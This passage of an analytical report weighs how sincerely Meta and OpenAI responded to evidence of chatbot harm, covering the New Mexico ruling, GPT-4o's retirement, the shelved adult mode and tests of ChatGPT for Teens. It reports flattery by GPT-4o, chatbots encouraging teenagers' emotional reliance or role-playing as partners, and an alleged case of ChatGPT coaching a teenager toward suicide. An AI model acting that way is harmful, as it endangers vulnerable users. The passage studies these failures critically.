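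No court had ordered the pause, but Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harms to children, and the New Mexico trial opened on 2 February. New Mexico's filing about the chatbots became public three days after the announcement. As the defendant, Meta may well have known the filing was coming.

Timing like this can arise by chance. If a company faces a trial, a hearing or a damaging story about once a month, an announcement on a random day has nearly a one in four chance of falling in the week before one. Three such events within ten days are harder to explain by chance, although two of them came from the same case. The pause seems to have been at least partly preparation for court. It also went well beyond what Reuters had exposed, since Meta could have kept the characters and only banned romance.

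The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued that summer, mostly concerns how Facebook and Instagram recommend accounts and keep teenagers online. It also requires Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor. The rule for adults closely resembles what Sinha and Davis had wanted 31 months earlier.

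The judge criticized Meta's explanation of how things had gone wrong. The company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet he wrote that it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He thought it foreseeable that teenagers would use the chatbots mischievously and come to harm. He did not decide why Meta had written its internal rules as it had.

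PBS reports that the order protects only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline to introduce the measures, and that the company plans to appeal. Meta's obligations last five years, though that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The judge acknowledged that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. He forbade it to weaken the minimum standards he set unless the state agrees in writing or the court gives permission. This is good for teenagers in New Mexico, but it makes Meta's sincerity harder to judge, because Meta must keep to those standards whether or not it believes in them.

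A much larger settlement followed on 26 August 2026, when Meta resolved claims by 51 other attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to addict children. Meta (2026) lists changes including daily time limits, night-time blocks, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day, giving Meta six months to change its apps. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was disappointed by the settlement's omissions. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped for the full strength of his state's protections, including the "direct ban" on romantic chatbot interactions with minors.

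The omission does not show that Meta fought to keep such interactions. The states had sued over social media, so they may have cared more about time limits than chatbots, and may also have planned to deal with chatbots separately. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez had already begun drafting a state law on chatbots.

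If the New Mexico order survives the appeal, Meta will have to stop its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers in Santa Fe, but neither that order nor, by Torrez's account, the settlement will directly require the same in Denver. Researchers could open test accounts for teenagers in both cities and compare the answers. If the chatbots gave the same refusals in both, Meta would be applying the rule more widely than the court required. That would be modest evidence that Meta had changed its mind about what is good for teenagers, because running a single version for the whole country is also cheaper. If the chatbots were stricter only in New Mexico, it would be very hard to argue that Meta had changed its mind.

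### When exposure gives managers new information

Public exposure often gives a large company new information as well as putting pressure on it, which weakens the inference from a forced change. A moderator or engineer may know about a problem for months while the people who could fix it don't, because each layer of management passes on only part of what it hears. A news story can reach those people in a morning. Managers may also learn from it how outsiders see a rule that had come to look normal inside the company, and a decent person might take widespread shock as a reason to reconsider.

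If that is what happened, waiting for the exposure is much weaker evidence against the company. In the invented example, suppose that news of harm often fails to reach the top, so that even a sincere deployer makes an unforced change only 30% of the time, not 70%. The other figures stay the same. An observer who sees a change only after exposure then ends up at

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 51%

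An observer can learn almost nothing about the company's sincerity from this episode. Failing to pass on warnings about children is still a serious fault on the company's part, but it is different from defending a policy in bad faith, and the remedy would be better reporting lines.

In Meta's case, this reply is more convincing for some of the passages than for others. Zuckerberg and other senior managers may never have seen the lines about young children until Reuters sent its questions. But they almost certainly already knew that romance between chatbots and teenagers was controversial, since Clegg, Sinha and Davis had all objected to parts of the plan for companions, and the employees' messages describe Zuckerberg's decisions about it. The legal and policy departments had also approved the rules, so the people responsible for catching such passages had a chance to do so.

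Meta's internal records could settle much of this. The document's edit history would show who wrote the passages, whether anyone had tried to remove them before August 2025, and what answer that person got. Emails sent between Reuters' questions and the deletion would show what managers asked first. Managers who had just learned of a danger to children would have someone search the logs to find out how many children had had such conversations, while managers worried mainly about the story would focus on what Reuters had and when it would publish.

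The revised rules would be the easiest record for Meta to release. They would show whether Meta responded only to Reuters, by removing the passages it quoted, or to the problem itself, by also correcting similar rules in the 200 pages that no reporter had noticed. Willison (2025) found the document's confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because rules like these are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, and he asked AI companies to be more open about them. Meta could publish the rules on children and still withhold any examples that might help people evade its filters.

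The New Mexico case has forced the release of some records of this kind. The messages Reuters describes show what some of Meta's staff feared when the companions were new, but they predate the spring of 2025 and so do not cover August, when Meta deleted the passages.

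## When adults want the feature back or want more of it

Character.AI and Meta had to decide what to do about children, but OpenAI's longest disputes over user choice involved adults. Some wanted an old model back, and others wanted ChatGPT to write erotica. These disputes are the hardest test of the third premise, that a deployer who respects user choice responds promptly and proportionately to evidence of harm.

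### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. According to Platformer, the reaction was the largest user backlash in the company's history. On 8 August, Altman announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He added that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

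TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some protesters said they had cancelled their subscriptions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry. It brought the model back only for paying users, although a principle of user choice applies equally to free users. Charging for an old model is reasonable because it costs money to run, but the decision looks more like an effort to keep customers than an application of the principle.

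Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their workflows. In the same post, which appears in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he said that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to particular models for "the past year or so". That makes the sudden removal harder to excuse, because the company should have expected it to distress some users.

OpenAI also restricted the restored model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, OpenAI could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had selected. Users in the #keep4o movement told Nolan they worried that this was happening without their consent or any notice. In August, Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

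OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models had adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It did not cite harm or emotional reliance. The retirement is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI responds to harm, even if GPT-4o was hurting people, because its stated reasons would apply equally to a harmless product with few users.

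The number of people affected is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives a figure of roughly 800,000, which implies 800 million users, about as many as ChatGPT had weekly the previous autumn.

The 0.1% figure also understates demand for GPT-4o, because most users couldn't choose it. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid for ChatGPT and so could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Some people may also have stopped using GPT-4o because OpenAI kept moving their most personal conversations to another model.

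### What users said they had lost

Two studies of posts on X show the protesters' reasons in their own words. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss a huge blow. Another, who had a companion called Rui, wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

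When OpenAI later explained why it had restored GPT-4o, it cited creative work and a preference for the model's "conversational style and warmth". It didn't mention users' friendships with the model, although attachment came up about twice as often as work in the posts Lai studied. Helping people finish a creative project is much easier to defend than giving them back a friend the company thinks they may be too attached to.

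Many protesters objected to losing the choice itself, regardless of how good GPT-4o was. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to make claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, though people who write that a company "forced" something on them may simply be more inclined to talk about rights.

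Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them by topic and argument. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, and Lai's from only 381, so neither study shows what ordinary ChatGPT users thought.

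In an interview on the day he promised to bring GPT-4o back, Altman described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man" and warned against unhealthy reliance on AI. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that many users found this kind of concern condescending and paternalistic. They had a point about consistency, since OpenAI had announced a move away from "AI paternalism" six months earlier. But GPT-4o did have a problem with flattery, so a user with a good argument about rights could still be getting bad advice from it.

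Withdrawing a companion can itself hurt people. Lai reviews research showing that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users experienced the change as the death of their companion and felt grief and betrayal. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, users who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it on another service, while others mourned it as lost for good. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users may be fine after losing GPT-4o but that the most attached could grieve as they would for a friend. A restriction is therefore likely to cause the most suffering among the people it is meant to protect.

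### Whether attachment is evidence of harm

Some critics see the protest itself as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's argument that users' attachment is a safety concern because a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so strongly that they fight to stop its retirement. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a post on X and hoped it would die soon.

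Strong attachment to a feature does not by itself show that people weren't choosing it freely. If it did, wanting something more would make a person's preference count for less, and no protest against a company's decision could succeed. People have bred dogs to be lovable for thousands of years, and nobody takes an owner's grief as proof that the dog was bad for them.

The critics' stronger argument is about how GPT-4o became so likeable. OpenAI had trained at least one version partly on users' ratings and chosen it partly because people came back to it, so the company's own methods may have caused some of the attachment. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, the model it had restored. A company that respects choice could still offer such a model to adults, but it should tell them what it has found before they choose.

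OpenAI was unusually well placed to find out whether the attachment was harmful. In August 2025 it took GPT-4o away from nearly everyone, then gave it back to paying users only. It could have compared heavy users who lost the model for good with similar heavy users who regained it, to see which group later showed fewer signs of distress or dependence. The groups would have differed in income and other ways, but OpenAI could have partly allowed for this by checking how each was doing before August. The critics' case would be much stronger if people who lost GPT-4o recovered within weeks and began to use ChatGPT less compulsively, and the users' case would be much stronger if they remained miserable.

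OpenAI also had less disruptive ways to protect heavy users. After it published a study with MIT in March 2025, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. People can dismiss a reminder and lose almost nothing, so this delay counts more clearly against OpenAI than its reluctance to withdraw GPT-4o.

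### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". He said the restrictions OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* quotes his promise to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", which he said was possible because OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues.

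Thirteen days later, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional attachment. The estimates imply more than a million such users a week, which contradicts Altman if he meant that few people were now in serious trouble while using ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported a large fall in answers below its standards, which supports him if he meant that ChatGPT now responded to such people better. But better answers to people in crisis are little evidence of whether erotic conversations would make some adults dependent. The estimate for emotional attachment was the most relevant, and OpenAI published no earlier count to show that it had fallen.

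OpenAI also announced the erotica plan before its new advisers had given their opinion on it. Hours earlier that day, it had introduced a council of outside specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction to advise it and ask questions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its decisions. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

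The council's two main objections have different implications for user choice. The first was that minors would get around the protections. A defender of adults' freedom can accept this, since nobody in the dispute claimed that children should have erotica. The second was that adults could become emotionally dependent. One member referred to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's own staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships.

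The second objection was a forecast, because nobody had used the feature yet. A company can listen to a forecast, disagree and still be sincere. However, OpenAI later said it shelved the feature because long-term research was needed, and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) links this to a lack of hard data on the effects. That data was also lacking in October, when Altman promised the feature within weeks, and in January, when the council objected.

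### How many teenagers the software would misread

OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction to keep minors out. The software at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also gives the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week as around 100 million. Multiplying the two gives

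100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

By that calculation, the software would treat 12 million minors a week as adults. This assumes that the 100 million figure is right, that the minors in the tests resembled real ones, and that the error rate had not changed since. It also assumes that the software misclassified 12% of minors, but NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* describes the 12% as a share of tests. If half of those tests involved adults, the error rate for minors would be 24%, and the total would be 24 million. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, which would make the total about 10 million.

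Far fewer than 12 million minors might have seen erotica. Altman had promised it to verified adults, and OpenAI said it would treat anyone whose age was uncertain as under 18, so there might have been further checks. Many teenagers would not have asked for it. But if only 5% of the minors mistaken for adults got through and wanted to use the feature, that would still be 600,000 a week. OpenAI replied that its software performs to industry standards and that no system will ever be foolproof. This is true, but a company can wait to launch an erotic feature until the errors are rarer.

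As at Character.AI, reducing those errors would burden adults. Of 800 million weekly users, 700 million would be adults. Suppose the software wrongly treats 5% of them, or 35 million people, as minors. A stricter setting might halve the number of missed minors from 12 million to 6 million but double the number of misclassified adults to 70 million. For each additional teenager kept out, about six more adults would lose their normal access until they proved their age. The adult error rates and the effect of the stricter setting are invented.

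Adults misread as teenagers had already complained by March 2026, and OpenAI offered them an identity check through the company Persona, according to Particle News' *OpenAI puts ChatGPT adult mode on hold indefinitely*. The check is a nuisance for most people but a bigger obstacle for anyone without an identity document. Since August 2026, the alternative has been the teenagers' version, which excludes all romantic language, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*.

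### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

In December 2025 an OpenAI executive moved the feature's launch to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March the company delayed it again without setting a new date. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson saying that other work, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality, mattered to more users. In the last week of March, about five months after the original announcement, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely.

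OpenAI said it wanted to study emotional attachment first, which closely matches the council's warning. But the council gave that warning in January, and OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two more months. The warning became public in March, between the second delay and the shelving, so bad publicity may have led OpenAI to shelve the feature when the private warning alone had not.

Technical problems explain the delays better. Besides the errors in age prediction, engineers struggled to make models write sexual content reliably after training them to avoid it. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, The Next Web reports. These problems would justify postponing the launch, but they don't explain why OpenAI also discussed scrapping the project entirely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts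 "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports.

According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer products and turning towards productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. It announced the closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week.

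The company most likely dropped the feature because of these pressures combined. Technical problems had made it expensive, investors saw little to gain from it, and the company's retreat from side projects gave it an occasion to act. The retreat best explains the timing, because nothing known about the research or the age checks changed that week. However, this account relies heavily on anonymous sources in two newspapers, and people who opposed a project tend to remember their own objections as decisive.

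The Decoder reports that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue, and that OpenAI gave the plan up when investors thought the gains would be small. If this is right, the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI responds to warnings of harm. It also counts somewhat against the claim that the company wanted the feature out of respect for adults, because adults' entitlement to erotica would not depend on whether it was profitable. But, as in Character.AI's case, a right to receive something does not oblige a company to supply it, so dropping an unprofitable feature does not prove that the stated respect for adults was a pretext.

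OpenAI withdrew the features but kept the principle of "treating adults like adults". It used that phrase in its notice retiring GPT-4o, where it promised progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults. In March, when it postponed erotica for the second time, a spokesperson told Axios that it still believed in the principle. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI had not launched the feature by early December.

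A company can give up any one product and still hold to its principle, but the principle has to make some difference to what the company does. OpenAI could show that its principle does so by reporting what its research has found and saying which results would lead it to offer or abandon the feature. Without a published schedule, the pause could last for years without anyone learning anything.

### Two ways to disregard choice

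A deployer could follow either of two extreme policies without knowing anything about its users. If it never restricts anything for adults, it treats every click as a free decision, including clicks by people who have tried to stop and can't. It has stopped asking whether people are choosing at all, even though its policy looks like the greatest possible respect for choice. If it instead withdraws a feature as soon as anyone complains, it lets one unhappy user decide for everybody else, without asking whether the others understood the risk and wanted the feature anyway.

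The second company would score very well if only speed and extent were measured, so the third premise also has to count a hasty or sweeping restriction as a failure, even when it makes people safer. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o both from people who used it happily for work and from people who depended on it, then restored it within days for paying users in both groups. Both decisions were made quickly, and neither distinguished between the two groups.

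A proportionate policy would try to separate the users who are harmed from those who are not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of 100,000 GPT-4o users were dependent on it in a way that hurt them. Keeping the model for everyone would leave all 10,000 unprotected, while removing it would take it from 90,000 people who were doing fine. If OpenAI instead rerouted troubling conversations, and its software caught 80% of the dependent users and 15% of the others, it would reach 8,000 people who needed help and interrupt 13,500 who did not. Rerouting can therefore be a better compromise than either extreme, provided that users know it is happening, because they need that information to object or go elsewhere.

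How a company withdraws a feature also matters. Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days and a shrinking daily limit before it ended open-ended chat. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it gave adults no transition in August 2025 and 15 days in early 2026, though by then they had known for months that the model would not last. Lai recommends that companies plan for the end of such relationships by offering archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive would cost OpenAI little and would not keep anyone talking to GPT-4o. Continued access would do more for people who relied on the model for work, but it would also prolong the dependence of anyone it was hurting.

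## Whether OpenAI's protections for teenagers have held

OpenAI introduced four sets of protections for teenagers in the year after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his death. It was also arguing with adults about GPT-4o and erotica during this time. The company acted fairly fast, and the protections as described cover much of what worried parents had asked for, but this doesn't show whether they still work six months later.

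*Durability* means how well a change keeps protecting people after it takes effect. A change lacks durability if it fails in real use or if the company later undoes it. Outsiders can learn from an announcement how quickly a company acted and roughly how far it went, but they need months of checking to judge durability. Durability is useful evidence of sincerity because a company that cares mainly about its reputation gets most of the benefit on launch day and has little reason to pay for upkeep that nobody will write about. But a protection can also fail because the problem is difficult, and it is very hard to recognize from typed messages that a teenager is suicidal.

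### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that it went on to isolate him from the people he loved and coach him towards suicide. They also allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety testing. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they sought mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI has since introduced weaker versions of the age verification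 and parental measures.

In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened a stricter rule on self-harm. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse conversations about self-harm, TIME reports. By May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o came out, the guidance was that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though it must not encourage self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) describes an allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules further two months before Adam died, by taking suicide and self-harm off a list in its Model Spec. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

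OpenAI published these rules, so the dispute is mostly about why it changed them. There is a respectable reason for the 2024 rule, since a chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide may leave that person alone when they most need help, and crisis counsellors try to keep people talking. But this reason holds only if the chatbot handles long conversations well. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. If managers knew that in 2024, they gave up a crude rule that worked for a better one that the model could not reliably follow in long conversations.

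OpenAI declined to discuss the new allegation but said it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that the company has denied the family's claims. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and had broken two rules in its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to get around its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

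The argument that a user broke the terms is a weak defence of how OpenAI treats teenagers, because the company did not check for the permission that its terms required. The breach may well matter to a court, however. The 100 referrals are better evidence that safeguards existed, but they also show that a referral may achieve little if the conversation continues as before.

The Raines have asked for a jury trial in San Francisco Superior Court, and their case appears to have been undecided in early December 2026.

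### From parental controls to a separate version

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reports that the company announced them after the suit. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) states that the company's work on users' distress had begun earlier. Both can be true if the suit sped up work already under way.

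OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation. Once linked, the teenager's account gets less graphic content and less romantic or violent role-play. The parent can set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work and turn off voice, image generation and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it finds acute distress. OpenAI admitted that its guardrails "can be bypassed" by someone who tries.

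The controls do nothing for a teenager whose account isn't linked. A teenager can decline the invitation or unlink later, although unlinking notifies the parent. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write that parental controls on social media fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They also list the number of linked accounts among the things that outsiders don't know. Suppose that one teenager in five has a linked parent and that alerts catch half of all crises. Then the share of crises that a parent hears about is

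0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

Perfect alerts would raise this to only 20%. OpenAI could do more good by persuading more families to link their accounts than by improving the alerts, unless the alerts are much worse than this example assumes.

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The principles apply to every teenager OpenAI can identify, whether or not their accounts are linked, but they describe intended behaviour, and a model can fail to follow them.

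On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which was meant to find teenagers who hadn't given their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner has stated. If the software estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT restricts gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The software wrongly flags some adults, and in one set of tests it missed about 12% of teenagers.

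OpenAI also had a commercial motive for sorting users by age. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the rollout came as the company prepared to allow adult content. This doesn't make the protection insincere, since the same software serves both purposes, and OpenAI kept age prediction after it shelved its plan for erotica in March.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued. It went to free and paid personal accounts worldwide, except in Australia, where MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the expected date. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters rather than a separate product, and ChatGPT turns it on for anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. It added parental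 alerts about eating disorders and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI also planned to show teenagers its existing break reminders more often. The new version set stricter rules about relationships. The model "shouldn't call itself a friend", OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said in remarks that Constantin quotes.

### A test before and after the launch

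Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, has checked these protections several times. Robbie Torney, a senior director there, called the parental controls "a good starting point" when OpenAI released them. In October 2025, however, the organization rated ChatGPT "High Risk" (Common Sense Media, 2025). After a later test of four chatbots, including ChatGPT, it reported that companies had made progress on suicide prevention but that the chatbots still failed systematically on conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

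The most thorough check of OpenAI's protections for teenagers is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 7 October. The researchers had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so they could send the same prompts to the new version and compare the answers. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They rated the new version an "unacceptable risk" and found failures in parental alerts, help in a crisis, friend-like talk, homework and age prediction.

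The rating sounds worse than some of the results behind it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that a severe harm, even an infrequent one, is enough for the worst rating, however well the product does elsewhere. That rule is defensible for products that children use, but it makes the individual findings more informative than the rating.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch, and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It was less reliable when a request was indirect. For example, when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as a partner.

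### Alerts that did not arrive

Parents are likely to rely most on the alerts. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but none arrived in that time or later. The institute's longer tests, run over weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

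The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how alarming a message is. OpenAI replied that parents' and teenagers' accounts can take several hours to finish linking and that much of the testing took place before then (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This explanation is simpler and would also account for why only the older accounts produced alerts.

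The delay of roughly three hours that OpenAI describes doesn't explain everything. The institute's records showed that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than that, though it did not publish how many. Before the launch, testers used a single linked account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for crisis help, and these produced only two alerts. The institute could settle much of the disagreement by linking a dozen accounts, waiting a day and repeating the test.

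OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after the institute's tests. A parent who links accounts after a frightening evening would reasonably expect some protection that night.

More alerts would not always be better. One of the teenagers the testers invented was a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might have endangered a real girl in her situation. The institute counts the missing alerts in her case as failures like the rest. A company that cared about teenagers might want a person to review such a case before any alert is sent, as OpenAI promised in 2025, even if this delayed the alerts.

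### Crisis help before and after

For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered a 13-year-old's linked account in response to those 201 prompts:

| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
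|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute wants to see 95% on the severe harms it tests for. ChatGPT was far below that both times, so its teenage users had a gap in their protection with or without the new version. The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six more missed prompts and could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell more, and the fall was concentrated in a few conditions. It went from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm, it went from 88% to 77%.

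OpenAI replied that, in its own much larger data, under-18s saw more hotline information during the period. OpenAI's and the institute's findings could both be true. Many American teenagers go back to school in late August, and if more of them used ChatGPT in September, they could have seen more hotline information even if each troubled conversation was less likely to include it. OpenAI could show whether this happened by publishing the percentage of troubled conversations that included a hotline before and after the launch.

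Referrals are also an imperfect measure, as OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's conversations suggests. The institute's clinicians thought that much of the new advice was sound, and sending a depressed 13-year-old to a parent may often be better than giving out a phone number. The drop in questions is harder to defend. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did.

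The institute acknowledges that it can't say what caused these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. It also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. But a teenager loses the same protection whether OpenAI removed it on purpose or lost it in an update. Every new model can undo safeguards that worked in the last one, so a company has to retest them each time. OpenAI has begun to report tests for under-18s in its system cards. The institute's results may already be out of date, since OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT on the day the institute published them.

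### Friend-like talk and homework

OpenAI's new rules about relationships seem to have changed very little. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers after the launch were functionally the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also named a favourite colour and told a tester that it liked their chats. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none.

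This finding doesn't depend on how long the accounts had been linked, so OpenAI's main objection doesn't apply to it. It also concerns emotional reliance, the harm that OpenAI's new rules were supposed to reduce. OpenAI had already considered the case for friendliness when it wrote those rules: a friendly manner is probably harmless in any single answer, and a cold chatbot might put off a lonely teenager who needs help.

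In the homework tests, ChatGPT often showed a button labelled "Show me the answer" while Study Hours was on. Teenagers could also leave the tutoring mode by deleting a short tag from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Axios that the exit is intentional and that it had consulted education experts and teenagers about it. It describes the button as a way to give teenagers agency over how they learn.

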